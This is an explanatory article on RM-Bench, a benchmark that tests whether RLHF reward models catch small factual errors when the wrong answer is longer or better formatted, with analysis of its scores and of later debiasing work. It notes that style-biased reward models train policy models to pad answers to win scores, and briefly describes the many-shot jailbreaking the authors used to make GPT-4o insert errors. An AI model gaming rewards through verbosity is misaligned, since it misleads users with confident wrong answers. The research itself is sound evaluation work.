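# RM-Bench: Yantao Liu and colleagues on reward models that miss small errors in content

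## What reward models do and how RM-Bench tests them

RM-Bench tests reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Yantao Liu and colleagues introduced it in *RM-Bench* (2024) to find out whether a reward model gives a lower score to an answer with a small but decisive error, and whether it still does so when the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. Liu and Yixin Cao were then at Fudan University; Zijun Yao, Lei Hou and Juanzi Li were at Tsinghua University; and Rui Min was at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper as an oral presentation in 2025.

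A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for a better answer. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy model, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy model towards answers that score well. People cannot grade every answer during training, so the reward model's scores replace human grades. Developers also use reward models after training, in a method called Best-of-N, where the policy model writes N answers to one prompt and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, RLHF makes that kind more common and Best-of-N selects it for the user.

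Automatic checkers can do part of this work in mathematics and programming, where there is a right answer to compare against, but they can still make mistakes. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, gives the example of a checker that rejects "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours".

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models are language models with a different last step. In the usual design, described by Miao, Liang and Du (2026) in *AdaJudge*, the model takes the prompt and the answer as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with). It computes a vector for every token, and a small final layer turns the last token's vector into a single score. This kind of reward model, which outputs a score without written reasoning, is called a classifier reward model.

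Developers train it on preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Write *x* for the prompt, *y*<sub>c</sub> for the chosen response, *y*<sub>r</sub> for the rejected response and *R* for the score. Training then minimises the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where E is the average over the training pairs and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula reads the gap between the two scores as a probability that the chosen response is the better one. With no gap the probability is one half and the loss 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction brings the loss down to 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13.

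This formula has no term for truth, so the network can produce the gap from any feature that tends to separate chosen from rejected responses in the data, such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets.

To test a finished reward model, researchers give it new pairs and count how often the chosen response gets the higher score:

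$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big(R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of test pairs, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. Random guessing gives 50%. A correct ranking counts the same whether the two scores differ by 0.01 or by 5.

### What was wrong with the earlier tests

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known earlier test, already used this measure. Liu and colleagues object to how such tests produce their pairs of answers. They argue that, to save money, test builders often have a strong language model write the good answer and a weak one write the bad answer. The two models write in different styles, so a reward model can get a perfect score by recognizing style, even if it is insensitive to content.

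That complaint is only partly true of RewardBench. Its harder chat section includes adversarial pairs that other researchers made to fool automatic judges, and its code section compares correct programs with buggy ones. But style can also give away the answer in the mathematics section. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the correct answer there often has its result inside a LaTeX box command and the wrong answer does not, so the box alone is a strong clue. Scores on RewardBench were also getting close to the maximum. Zhilin Wang records that the best score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December, and guesses that only about 95% of the labels are correct, in which case further gains mean little.

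Liu and colleagues illustrate how a reward model can miss a small error with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. They scored the answers with URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a public reward model. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum *superposition*, scored 4.48. The second answer replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" (a link between the states of two particles), which made it false, and scored 4.47. The third added a clause to the end of the false answer about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is, and scored 4.66.

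The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause, which adds almost no information, raised it by 0.19. The reward model ranks the two short answers correctly but scores the long false answer above the short true one. One example is weak evidence about reward models in general, and Liu and colleagues devoted the rest of the work to producing many such pairs.

### How the pairs are made

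RM-Bench has four domains: chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat, the team took prompts from AlpacaEval, a common set of test questions for chatbots, and removed 286 that do not depend on facts about the world. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the other 519, and then to insert errors into its own answers. To get the errors, they used many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of examples of unwanted behaviour leads the model to continue the pattern. Their prompt had 23 examples, including false claims that the knee has three cruciate ligaments and that Isaac Newton developed the theory of relativity. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and that the altered copy contained the error. The team dropped any prompt that failed either check, which removed most of the 519.

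For mathematics and code, the team did not need to insert errors deliberately. GPT-4o answered each prompt several times with some randomness, and the team checked the answers automatically, against a reference answer for mathematics and with unit tests (small programs that run the code and check its output) for code. Each test item pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. The team dropped prompts that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.

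One code item shows how small the error in a rejected response can be. The task is to write a function that takes a number as text and returns the closest integer, rounding exact halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected response converts the text to a number and calls Python's built-in `round`, which sends exact halves to the nearest *even* integer and so turns 14.5 into 14. The same program correctly returns 16 for 15.5, so a careless check could miss the bug. The longer version of the rejected response also wrongly states that `round` moves halves away from zero. The chosen response tests for a half first and handles it separately. To rank the pair correctly for the right reason, a reward model has to encode how Python rounds halves or infer it.

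Safety items pair a refusal with a helpful answer, and the correct choice depends on whether the prompt is harmful. For 157 prompts that look alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the chosen response helps and the rejected response refuses. GPT-4o wrote both, and was told to be over-cautious when writing the refusals. For 284 harmful prompts, the chosen response is a refusal from GPT-4o. The rejected response contains the dangerous content and comes from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safeguards.

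### Three styles and nine comparisons

Each item then gets style variants. GPT-4o's ordinary answers are long and use Markdown, the simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. The team had GPT-4o strip the Markdown to get a detailed plain-text version, and then summarise that version to get a concise one. An item therefore has three chosen and three rejected responses, and since any chosen response can meet any rejected one, it yields nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a 3 by 3 matrix:

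| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell holds the share of items that the reward model ranks correctly in that combination. Normal Accuracy averages the three cells on the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. Easy Accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style. Hard Accuracy averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

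A reward model that ignored content and always gave the more elaborate answer the higher score would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, for an average of 50%. A coin toss would also average 50%, but with about 50% on each. Because only the separate scores distinguish these two cases, much of the discussion of RM-Bench is about Hard Accuracy, including the 46.6% that made the paper known. A reward model that judged content alone would get about the same score on Easy, Normal and Hard.

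Average Accuracy, the overall score, weights the four domains equally regardless of size, so one chat item affects it about four times as much as one mathematics item. The safety scores in the 2024 paper are plain means of the harmless-prompt and harmful-prompt scores, while Wang and colleagues, who follow the official scoring code, weight the two halves by number of items. Weighting by items would raise the safety score of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper, from 95.7 to 96.5 and its average by about 0.2.

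### Where the design is weak

RM-Bench's main improvement on earlier tests was to have one model write both answers, but it doesn't do this for its 284 harmful prompts, about a fifth of the benchmark. For those, GPT-4o wrote the good answers and a much smaller model wrote the bad ones, an arrangement that Liu and colleagues criticise elsewhere. The safety pairs also aren't subtle, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. Telling a refusal from bank-robbery instructions is a different skill from catching one wrong word about quantum physics, so a high safety score isn't evidence that a reward model can catch small errors. Wang and colleagues point out that for the harmless prompts, real answers are naturally long and refusals short, which gives an advantage to reward models that overrate length.

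Length also gets into comparisons that are supposed to be free of it. These are the average lengths in tokens that Liu and colleagues report, with the chosen response first and the rejected response second:

| Domain | Items | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
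| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

In chat, the wrong answer is about 16% longer than the correct one in both detailed styles. Chat scores on the diagonal therefore partly reflect length bias, so a reward model that overrates length will look less sensitive to facts than it is. In mathematics and code, the correct and wrong answers are close in length.

The table also shows that the "Hard" task differs between domains. When a concise correct answer is compared with a wrong one with Markdown, the wrong answer is about twelve times as long in chat, a little over twice as long in mathematics, and only 1.3 times as long in code. A low Hard Accuracy is therefore harder to attribute to length in code than in chat.

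The rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged, but it did not entirely do so. Removing the Markdown shortened the safety answers by more than half, which is too much for the formatting symbols alone to explain. In one printed example, the formatted refusal to help with a bank break-in ends with a list of lawful alternatives, which the plain version condenses to a sentence. In the dataset's Schrödinger item, the two concise answers differ by one word, but in the Markdown versions only the correct answer mentions a Geiger counter and a hammer. There is also no concise version with Markdown, so the matrix cannot cleanly separate the effect of formatting from that of length.

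RM-Bench relies on GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues concede that a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour its style. They reply that none of the reward models they tested is built on it, that using GPT-4 models to build tests is common practice, and that they plan to add answers by other models. They don't address the reward models trained on preference data that GPT-4 labelled. Zhilin Wang reports that the performance of such models on RewardBench varied with whether GPT-4 or people had labelled the test pairs. The damage to RM-Bench is probably limited, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in most items, so favouring its style helps neither answer. The 284 harmful prompts are again the exception.

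Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and Markdown are only two of many style features. One reward model they looked at, tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm, strongly favoured code that came without any explanation, a bias that RM-Bench does not measure. They suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also raise scores. All the items in RM-Bench are in English.

The 2024 paper gives two counts of RM-Bench's chat items, 183 in the text and 129 in the table of statistics. (Its mathematics counts are also inconsistent, since it starts with 447 prompts and ends with 529 items.) Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B's chat Normal Accuracy of 79.96% fits the larger chat count. With three comparisons per item, 183 items give 549 comparisons, and 439 correct out of 549 is 79.96%. The smaller count gives 387 comparisons, and no whole number out of 387 produces that percentage. The team's code repository,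 THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, later added scores for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and these fit the smaller count. Its chat Hard Accuracy of 72.61% is 281 out of 387, and no whole number out of 549 matches it.

The team appears to have computed the paper's chat scores on 183 items and then released 129. Later papers also report 129 chat items, including *RM-R1* (2025), which is about reward models that reason, and one by Wang and colleagues, who report 1,327 prompts for the whole benchmark. The discrepancy slightly affects comparisons between old and new results. Miao and colleagues print the Skywork model's 2024 chat score of 69.5 next to new scores for their own models, and the two probably rest on different sets of questions. With only 129 chat items, a chat Hard Accuracy near 50% has a standard error between 2.5 and 4.4 points, depending on how strongly the three cells are correlated, so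 chat differences of a few points are weak evidence even when the questions are the same.

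## What the scores show about content and style

Liu and colleagues ran RM-Bench on 36 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score, 70.1%. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, which has more than forty times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 69.5%. The lowest average was 47.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On Hard Accuracy, 26 of the 36 models scored below 50%.

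These results are now out of date, since Wang and colleagues reprint a Hard Accuracy of 93.5% for a later Skywork model. The 2024 tables are still useful for working out what kind of mistake a reward model is making, because they split every score by domain and style.

A different model led each of the four domains: SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct in chat (78.6%), InternLM2-7B-Reward in mathematics (71.4%), Nemotron in code (59.4%) and Skywork in safety (95.7%). Safety scores raise the high averages considerably. The ten models with the best averages scored 85.5% to 95.7% in safety but 49.7% to 59.4% in code.

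### Where the 46.6% comes from

Skywork's Hard Accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics, 30.7% in code and 93.4% in safety, an average of 46.6%. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues present this figure as the average performance of "state-of-the-art models" under style interference, which sounds like a mean over many models. The mean Hard Accuracy of all 36 models is 43.9%.

None of the four domain scores is close to their 46.6% average. Skywork ranks almost all the safety pairs correctly but averages about 31% in the other three domains, which is too low to be explained by guessing. In mathematics the score is about ten standard errors below 50%, even if the three Hard comparisons for each item are counted as one observation. Reversing all of Skywork's rankings on the hard mathematics pairs would give about 72% accuracy. The model is responding reliably to some feature of these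 answers, and on the Hard pairs that feature is associated with the wrong answer.

Whether the overall figure falls below chance depends on how the domains are weighted. If every item counted equally, Skywork's Hard Accuracy would be about 51%, because safety makes up a third of the items but only a quarter of the official average. Some later work does weight items equally. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), who present *BIASREDUCER*, a method for editing biased reward models, report a Hard Accuracy of 58.3% for InternLM2-7B-Reward, compared with 45.1% in the 2024 table, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Skywork's result outside safety is safer to quote because it is about 30% with either weighting.

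*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a set of human preference data, understates the best Hard result. It describes the top-performing model on RM-Bench as reaching 70.1% overall and 56.1% on Hard, but the first score is Skywork's and the second is Nemotron's. Two other models in the full table reach almost 70% on Hard. Both have unusual profiles, which matter for what Hard Accuracy can show.

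### Insensitivity and style bias

A reward model can get a hard pair wrong because it barely registers the error, or because it registers the error but gives more weight to style. A simple model of the score gap separates the two:

$$R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r) = c + s\,b + \varepsilon$$

Here *c* is the content gap, or how much higher the correct answer scores on average when both answers have the same style. The style bonus *b* is the amount the more elaborate style adds to a score. The sign *s* is +1 for Easy pairs, 0 for Normal pairs and −1 for Hard pairs, and ε is all other variation between pairs, assumed to be symmetric around zero.

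On Normal pairs the style bonus cancels out, so accuracy depends on how large *c* is compared with the variation in ε. On Hard pairs the score gap centres on *c* − *b*. If the style bonus is larger than the content gap, this is negative, so the incorrect response scores higher in the typical hard pair and accuracy drops below 50%. This can happen even when the reward model penalises the error, as in the Schrödinger example, where the error lowered the score by 0.01 and the extra clause raised it by 0.19.

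The table applies this to Skywork in the domains other than safety. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume ε follows a bell curve, and their unit is its standard deviation. The content gap comes from Normal Accuracy, and the style bonus comes from the difference between Easy and Hard Accuracy.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content gap | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
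| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

These estimates put Hard Accuracy 3 to 9 points too high, but the pattern is clear enough. The three Hard scores are within six points of each other, but they have different causes. In chat, Skywork ranks four out of five pairs correctly when the styles match, so it does respond to most of the inserted errors. Its accuracy falls by 46 points when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In code, Skywork is only seven points above chance with matched styles, and even a modest style bonus is more than three times its content gap.

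In 2024, reward models were generally poor at detecting small errors in code. With matched styles, all 36 models scored between 48.1% and 60.5% in code, while the best Normal Accuracy was 71.6% in mathematics and 82.7% in chat. The wrong chat answers were longer, which would tend to lower the chat scores, so their length can't explain why those scores were the highest.

Liu and colleagues found more evidence that reward models miss errors when they examined Nemotron, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. They plotted both scores for the concise and detailed answers. If the correctness score worked as intended, it would separate right answers from wrong ones whatever their length, but it did so only in safety. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so even a score meant only for correctness gave little information about which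 answer was correct.

Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models are closer to "style preference models" than to judges of substance. That describes Skywork well in chat, but in code Skywork also has trouble telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Under the simple model above, removing Skywork's style bonus and changing nothing else would raise Hard Accuracy to about 80% in chat but only to about 57% in code.

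### High Hard Accuracy without sensitivity to content

Under the same simple model, Hard Accuracy depends partly on style, so it can't measure the ability to find the better response "based purely on substance", as Liu and colleagues describe it. If *b* is negative, meaning that the reward model gives higher scores to plainer answers, the better answer in every Hard pair gets a boost unrelated to content. A program that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy.

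The 2024 tables contain real cases. One is a classifier reward model from the Tulu 2.5 series of the Allen Institute for AI, trained on a preference dataset called Nectar. Here are its mathematics scores next to those of two other models:

| Reward model, mathematics only | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B classifier, Nectar | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 |
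| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |

The Nectar classifier's Hard Accuracy in mathematics is 63.6%, the fourth best of all 36 models. But its Normal Accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing, and its Easy Accuracy is correspondingly low. It shows no sign of telling correct mathematics from incorrect, and gets its Hard score by favoring short answers. InternLM2-20B-Reward is less than four points ahead on Hard, but its three scores are almost level, as expected of a reward model that responds to content. Judged on Hard Accuracy alone, the two models would look nearly equal, and the Nectar classifier would rank far above Skywork, which is much better at mathematics when the styles match.

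SOLAR, a chat model from Upstage, is a more mixed case. Upstage trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy model on preference data without a separate reward model. The probabilities that such a model assigns to an answer can serve as a score. SOLAR reached 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy. The Hard result partly reflects real skill, because SOLAR also had the best chat Normal Accuracy of any model, at 82.7%. In mathematics, though, it scored 60.0% on Hard, 52.3% on Normal and 44.5% on Easy, which looks like a weaker version of the Nectar classifier's pattern. On harmful prompts, where the chosen response is a refusal, its Easy Accuracy was 46.7%, so it scored a plainer dangerous answer above a more elaborate refusal more often than not. This preference for plain answers is also a bias, and it lowers SOLAR's accuracy on the pairs that are supposed to be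 easy.

Another DPO model from the Tulu series, trained on the HH-RLHF dataset, has the highest Hard Accuracy, at 69.6%. A classifier from the same series, trained on the same dataset, scored 49.7%, about 20 points lower. On Normal the DPO model leads by only 1.6 points, 63.0% to 61.4%, and on Easy it trails, 53.6% to 69.2%. Most of its lead on Hard therefore comes from a difference in how the two models respond to style.

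Outside safety, every model with a high Hard score also shows a preference for plain answers, though some show it more strongly than others. Of the 36 models, only SOLAR, the HH-RLHF DPO model and RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA average above 50% on Hard across chat, mathematics and code. The last two score higher on Hard than on Easy in all three domains, which is what a preference for plain answers produces. SOLAR does so in chat and mathematics, but in code it scores 42.5% on Hard and 56.0% on Easy, and its average over the three domains is only about three points higher on Hard than on Easy.

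A retraining experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the same thing within a single model. They trained a reward model on public preference data, then reweighted the training pairs to trade accuracy on the Easy pairs for accuracy on the Hard ones, and trained again. In chat, Hard Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while Easy Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%. Normal Accuracy went from 73.2% to 74.3%, which is within the noise, so the model was no better at telling true answers from false ones in the same style.

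The change is still useful if the goal is to stop long wrong answers from winning. But even with Easy and Hard Accuracy equal, both stayed about nine points below Normal Accuracy. The style bonus averaged roughly zero, but differences in style still added errors in both directions. Wang and colleagues also tried setting the weights by length alone, which overcorrected and left Hard Accuracy above Easy.

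Other attempts to remove bias show a similar trade-off. In tests from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing methods consistently raised accuracy on Hard and lowered it on Easy. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes a related point about the Easy side, noting that a reward model with a length bias gets high accuracy "trivially" when the longer answer is the right one. It therefore judges balance by whether accuracy is similar on pairs where the longer answer is right and pairs where the shorter one is.

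Normal Accuracy is the best guide to whether a reward model detects errors, and Easy Accuracy minus Hard Accuracy gives the direction and rough size of its style bias. These scores are best compared within each domain, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average. The Nectar classifier, for example, favours plain answers in mathematics but strongly favours elaborate ones in chat, where it scores 74.5% on Easy and 15.9% on Hard. Its overall scores, 61.5% on Easy and 45.4% on Hard, suggest a mild bias that it doesn't have in either domain.

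### Should the short correct answer always win?

This reading of the scores depends on the labels being correct. In the chat pairs that differ most in length, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is paired with an answer of about 489 tokens that contains an inserted error. RM-Bench counts the reward model as wrong if it scores the long answer higher, but that may not always be a mistake.

The long answer usually contains true and useful material that the short one lacks, since the short one is a summary. The errors also differ in how much they matter. Confusing superposition with entanglement ruins an answer about Schrödinger's cat, because superposition is what the answer is meant to explain. But one of the sample errors that Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o changes the salt in a tomato and egg stir-fry to pepper. Plenty of people would rather have a full recipe with that mistake than one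 correct sentence about scrambling eggs. The annotators checked whether each answer was correct, not which one they preferred. Reward models are also meant to judge presentation. In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang points out that early RLHF work aimed to capture aspects of human preference beyond correctness, including presentation style.

However, a reader who asks a factual question often can't spot an error, and a detailed, well-organised answer may make the error more convincing. A reward model that lets length offset false claims also trains the policy model to add text, which is an easier way to earn a high score than getting the facts right. Despite the remark about presentation, Zhilin Wang rates RM-Bench as high quality and recommended it above the other tests for general use.

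Both sides could probably accept a narrower principle, that verbosity alone should never make a wrong answer win. This is the stated aim of *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward-model biases, which doesn't try to make reward models neutral about length in general. The principle works well for the grade-school mathematics problems used there, where an answer can get much longer and stay just as correct. It doesn't settle how to judge the RM-Bench chat pairs, where the longer answer adds information as well as words.

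Human votes offer some evidence that reward models give style too much weight. Liu, Miao and colleagues collected pairs from a public set of human preferences in which the preferred answer was the one with the less favoured style. Five unedited reward models agreed with the human choice in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, so reward models do sometimes score the other answer higher when people want the plainer one. But the pairs were chosen because people went against the usual pattern, so even a reward model that had learned average human taste perfectly would do badly on them.

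The results of DeepSeek-R1 are more helpful here because its instructions didn't put correctness above completeness. Liu and colleagues asked this reasoning model to compare the answers in each pair using any criteria it found appropriate. It agreed with the labels on 84.2% of all chat pairs and 72.6% of the hard ones. Its agreement on the hard pairs suggests that most of the labels are reasonable. The drop could mean that R1 missed more errors in long answers, or that it sometimes judged a long answer with a small flaw to be more useful, but we can't tell which from the scores.

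In mathematics and code the drop almost disappears. R1 scored 93.6% on all mathematics pairs and 93.0% on the hard ones, and in code it scored 72.7% and 72.5%. The labels are also much harder to dispute in these domains, because clear layout and headings don't correct a wrong final result or make a failing program pass its tests. The objection to the labels can excuse some of Skywork's misses in chat, but very little of its poor performance in mathematics and code, where it scored 28.4% and 30.7%.

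## Why reward models miss the differences

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to style bias. They argue that reward models have learned to associate good presentation with good content, and so keep rewarding presentation when the content is false. The scores directly support part of this explanation, since changing only the style often changes which answer scores higher. Their account of how the models acquired the bias is a suggestion, because they trained no reward models themselves and rely on earlier critiques of RLHF and DPO for the link to training.

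The suggestion is plausible, because even a mild tendency in the preference data can strongly affect rankings. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs and the model can detect no other difference between the answers. The training loss is then lowest when the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the shorter one. That gap correctly represents a 60% probability. But RM-Bench only counts which score is higher, so the longer answer wins every pair in which the model detects no other difference. In the Schrödinger example, the factual error changed the score by only 0.01. A small style bonus is therefore enough to push a model that misses most errors far below 50% accuracy on Hard pairs.

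### A separate score for correctness

Style is only part of the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which could keep style from affecting the correctness score. But when Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores, right and wrong answers separated only in safety and overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Nemotron has trouble separating correctness from other factors. The overlap between the correctness scores of right and wrong answers doesn't quite establish that. If verbosity were affecting the correctness score, long answers would get higher correctness scores than short ones. The overlap could also mean that the model failed to detect the errors at all, leaving no correctness signal to separate. The plot also pools answers to different prompts, so a right answer to a hard question could score below a wrong answer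 to an easy one and still score above the wrong answer to its own prompt. But Nemotron's Normal Accuracy was only about 60% in both domains, so it often misranked answers to the same prompt too, and splitting the score didn't give it a reliable measure of correctness.

### DPO models as reward models

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the type of reward model matters. They took classifiers and DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 series, all with 13 billion parameters, and compared models trained on the same preference data. A DPO model has no scoring layer. Its score comes from how much preference training changed the probability of an answer:

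$$R(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model after DPO and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the same model before DPO. The positive constant β sets the scale, and *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to one prompt compete. (Liu and colleagues print the formula without the first β, which makes no difference to the ranking.) An answer scores well if DPO made it more likely than it was before. These are the average accuracies:

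| Training data | DPO with reference | Classifier | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

The DPO model scores higher on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the reference model accounts for this advantage, citing the drop in scores when they remove it.

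A simpler explanation for that drop is that, without a reference, the score is the log-probability of the answer, which every extra token lowers. If each token had a probability of one half, a 40-token answer would score −28 and a 489-token answer −339. Dividing by the reference probability cancels most of this penalty, because the long answer was improbable before DPO as well. The last column therefore shows that raw probability is a poor measure of quality, but not why a DPO model with its reference beats a classifier, which has no such penalty to cancel. The two also differ in training loss and in how they produce a score, and the comparison covers only one model per dataset and method.

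The DPO models have higher Normal Accuracy than the classifiers on all four datasets, but most of the lead is in chat, where it ranges from 6 to 22 points. In mathematics and code, the lead averages about one point, and the classifiers sometimes score higher. DPO doesn't consistently reduce style bias either. On Nectar, the DPO model scored 86.7% on Easy and 25.4% on Hard, a much wider gap than the classifier's 61.5% and 45.4%.

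### What the training data changes

The same four classifiers allow a rough test of whether style bias comes from preference data. The developers limited each dataset to 60,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. HH-RLHF contains human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, StackExchange contains answers from question-and-answer websites, and Chatbot Arena contains users' votes between chatbots. A language model ranked the answers in Nectar. The last two columns average the three domains other than safety.

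| Classifier's training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Normal, no safety | Hard, no safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 45.0 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 | 57.4 | 19.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 51.9 | 14.0 |

Hard Accuracy varies by 34 points and Normal Accuracy by only 7, so the choice of data affected how the classifiers respond to style much more than whether they detect errors. High Normal Accuracy also doesn't imply high Hard Accuracy. Outside safety, the StackExchange classifier has the best Normal Accuracy of the four but the second-worst Hard Accuracy.

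This comparison of four classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, is the best evidence in the 2024 paper that training data causes style bias, although Liu and colleagues don't use it that way. But it only compares finished models. Their datasets differ in topics, labellers and answer quality as well as in style, and nobody varied one of these while holding the others fixed. With matched styles, all four classifiers scored between 49% and 54% in code, so none had learned to find bugs.

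### Switching off formatting features

Experiments from 2026 test the causes more directly by changing a reward model and measuring how its scores change. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this without retraining the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

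They first had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip the markup without changing the words. They measured how much more active each feature was on the Markdown version, and kept the ten whose response was strongest and most consistent across pairs. When the reward model scored an answer, they set those ten features to zero, rebuilt the internal activity from the rest, and let the computation continue. Most of the candidate features were in the first few layers, where a model processes surface patterns.

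Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, or 7.3 on average. Easy Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average and Normal Accuracy by 1.0. A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 showed the same pattern, with a gain of 5.7 points on Hard and almost no change on Normal. Because the intervention targets formatting, these results are good evidence that formatting features cause some of the wrong rankings.

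As far as this method can show, formatting features don't cause most of the errors. The six Llama models scored on average 42 points higher on Easy than on Hard before the features were suppressed, and still about 30 points higher afterwards. Sun and colleagues write that the suppression lets models judge "based solely on semantic content", which is hard to reconcile with a gap that size. The Markdown and plain versions they compared had the same words, so the features had little chance to capture a preference for longer answers.

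The method can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues used only 50 pairs to find the features, Hard Accuracy rose by 0.8 points but Normal Accuracy fell by 4.6. When they took the features found in Skywork's model and switched them off in the Tulu 3 reward model, Hard Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal Accuracy fell by 10 points. The two models share a base architecture but evidently use the same features differently.

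Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder version, which failed. They averaged the difference in internal activity between Markdown and plain answers, and subtracted that average at each layer. Skywork's Hard Accuracy rose to 81.5%, but its Normal Accuracy fell to 54.0% and its Easy Accuracy to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues attribute the drops to entanglement, meaning that the average difference also contains information about content. Subtracting it at every layer may also have been too large a change.

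### Correcting for length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* targets five surface features at once: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. The method finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of these features across 500 RewardBench examples. It then fixes each of these neurons at its median value, so that they can no longer cause differences in score between answers.

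Scores on RM-Bench changed little. Hard Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the larger FsfairX. The paper suggests this is because the tuning procedure selected far fewer neurons in FsfairX, less than 0.1% compared with 1.7% in GRM. Easy Accuracy hardly changed in either model. The paper presents this as avoiding the usual trade-off, but it may only mean that the edit had little effect.

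Two simple length corrections in the same tests did much more. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. It raised Hard Accuracy by 5.6 points in GRM and 9.7 in FsfairX, and gave both models a better overall average than the neuron edits. The other, locally weighted regression, estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it, leaving only the part of the score that length doesn't predict.

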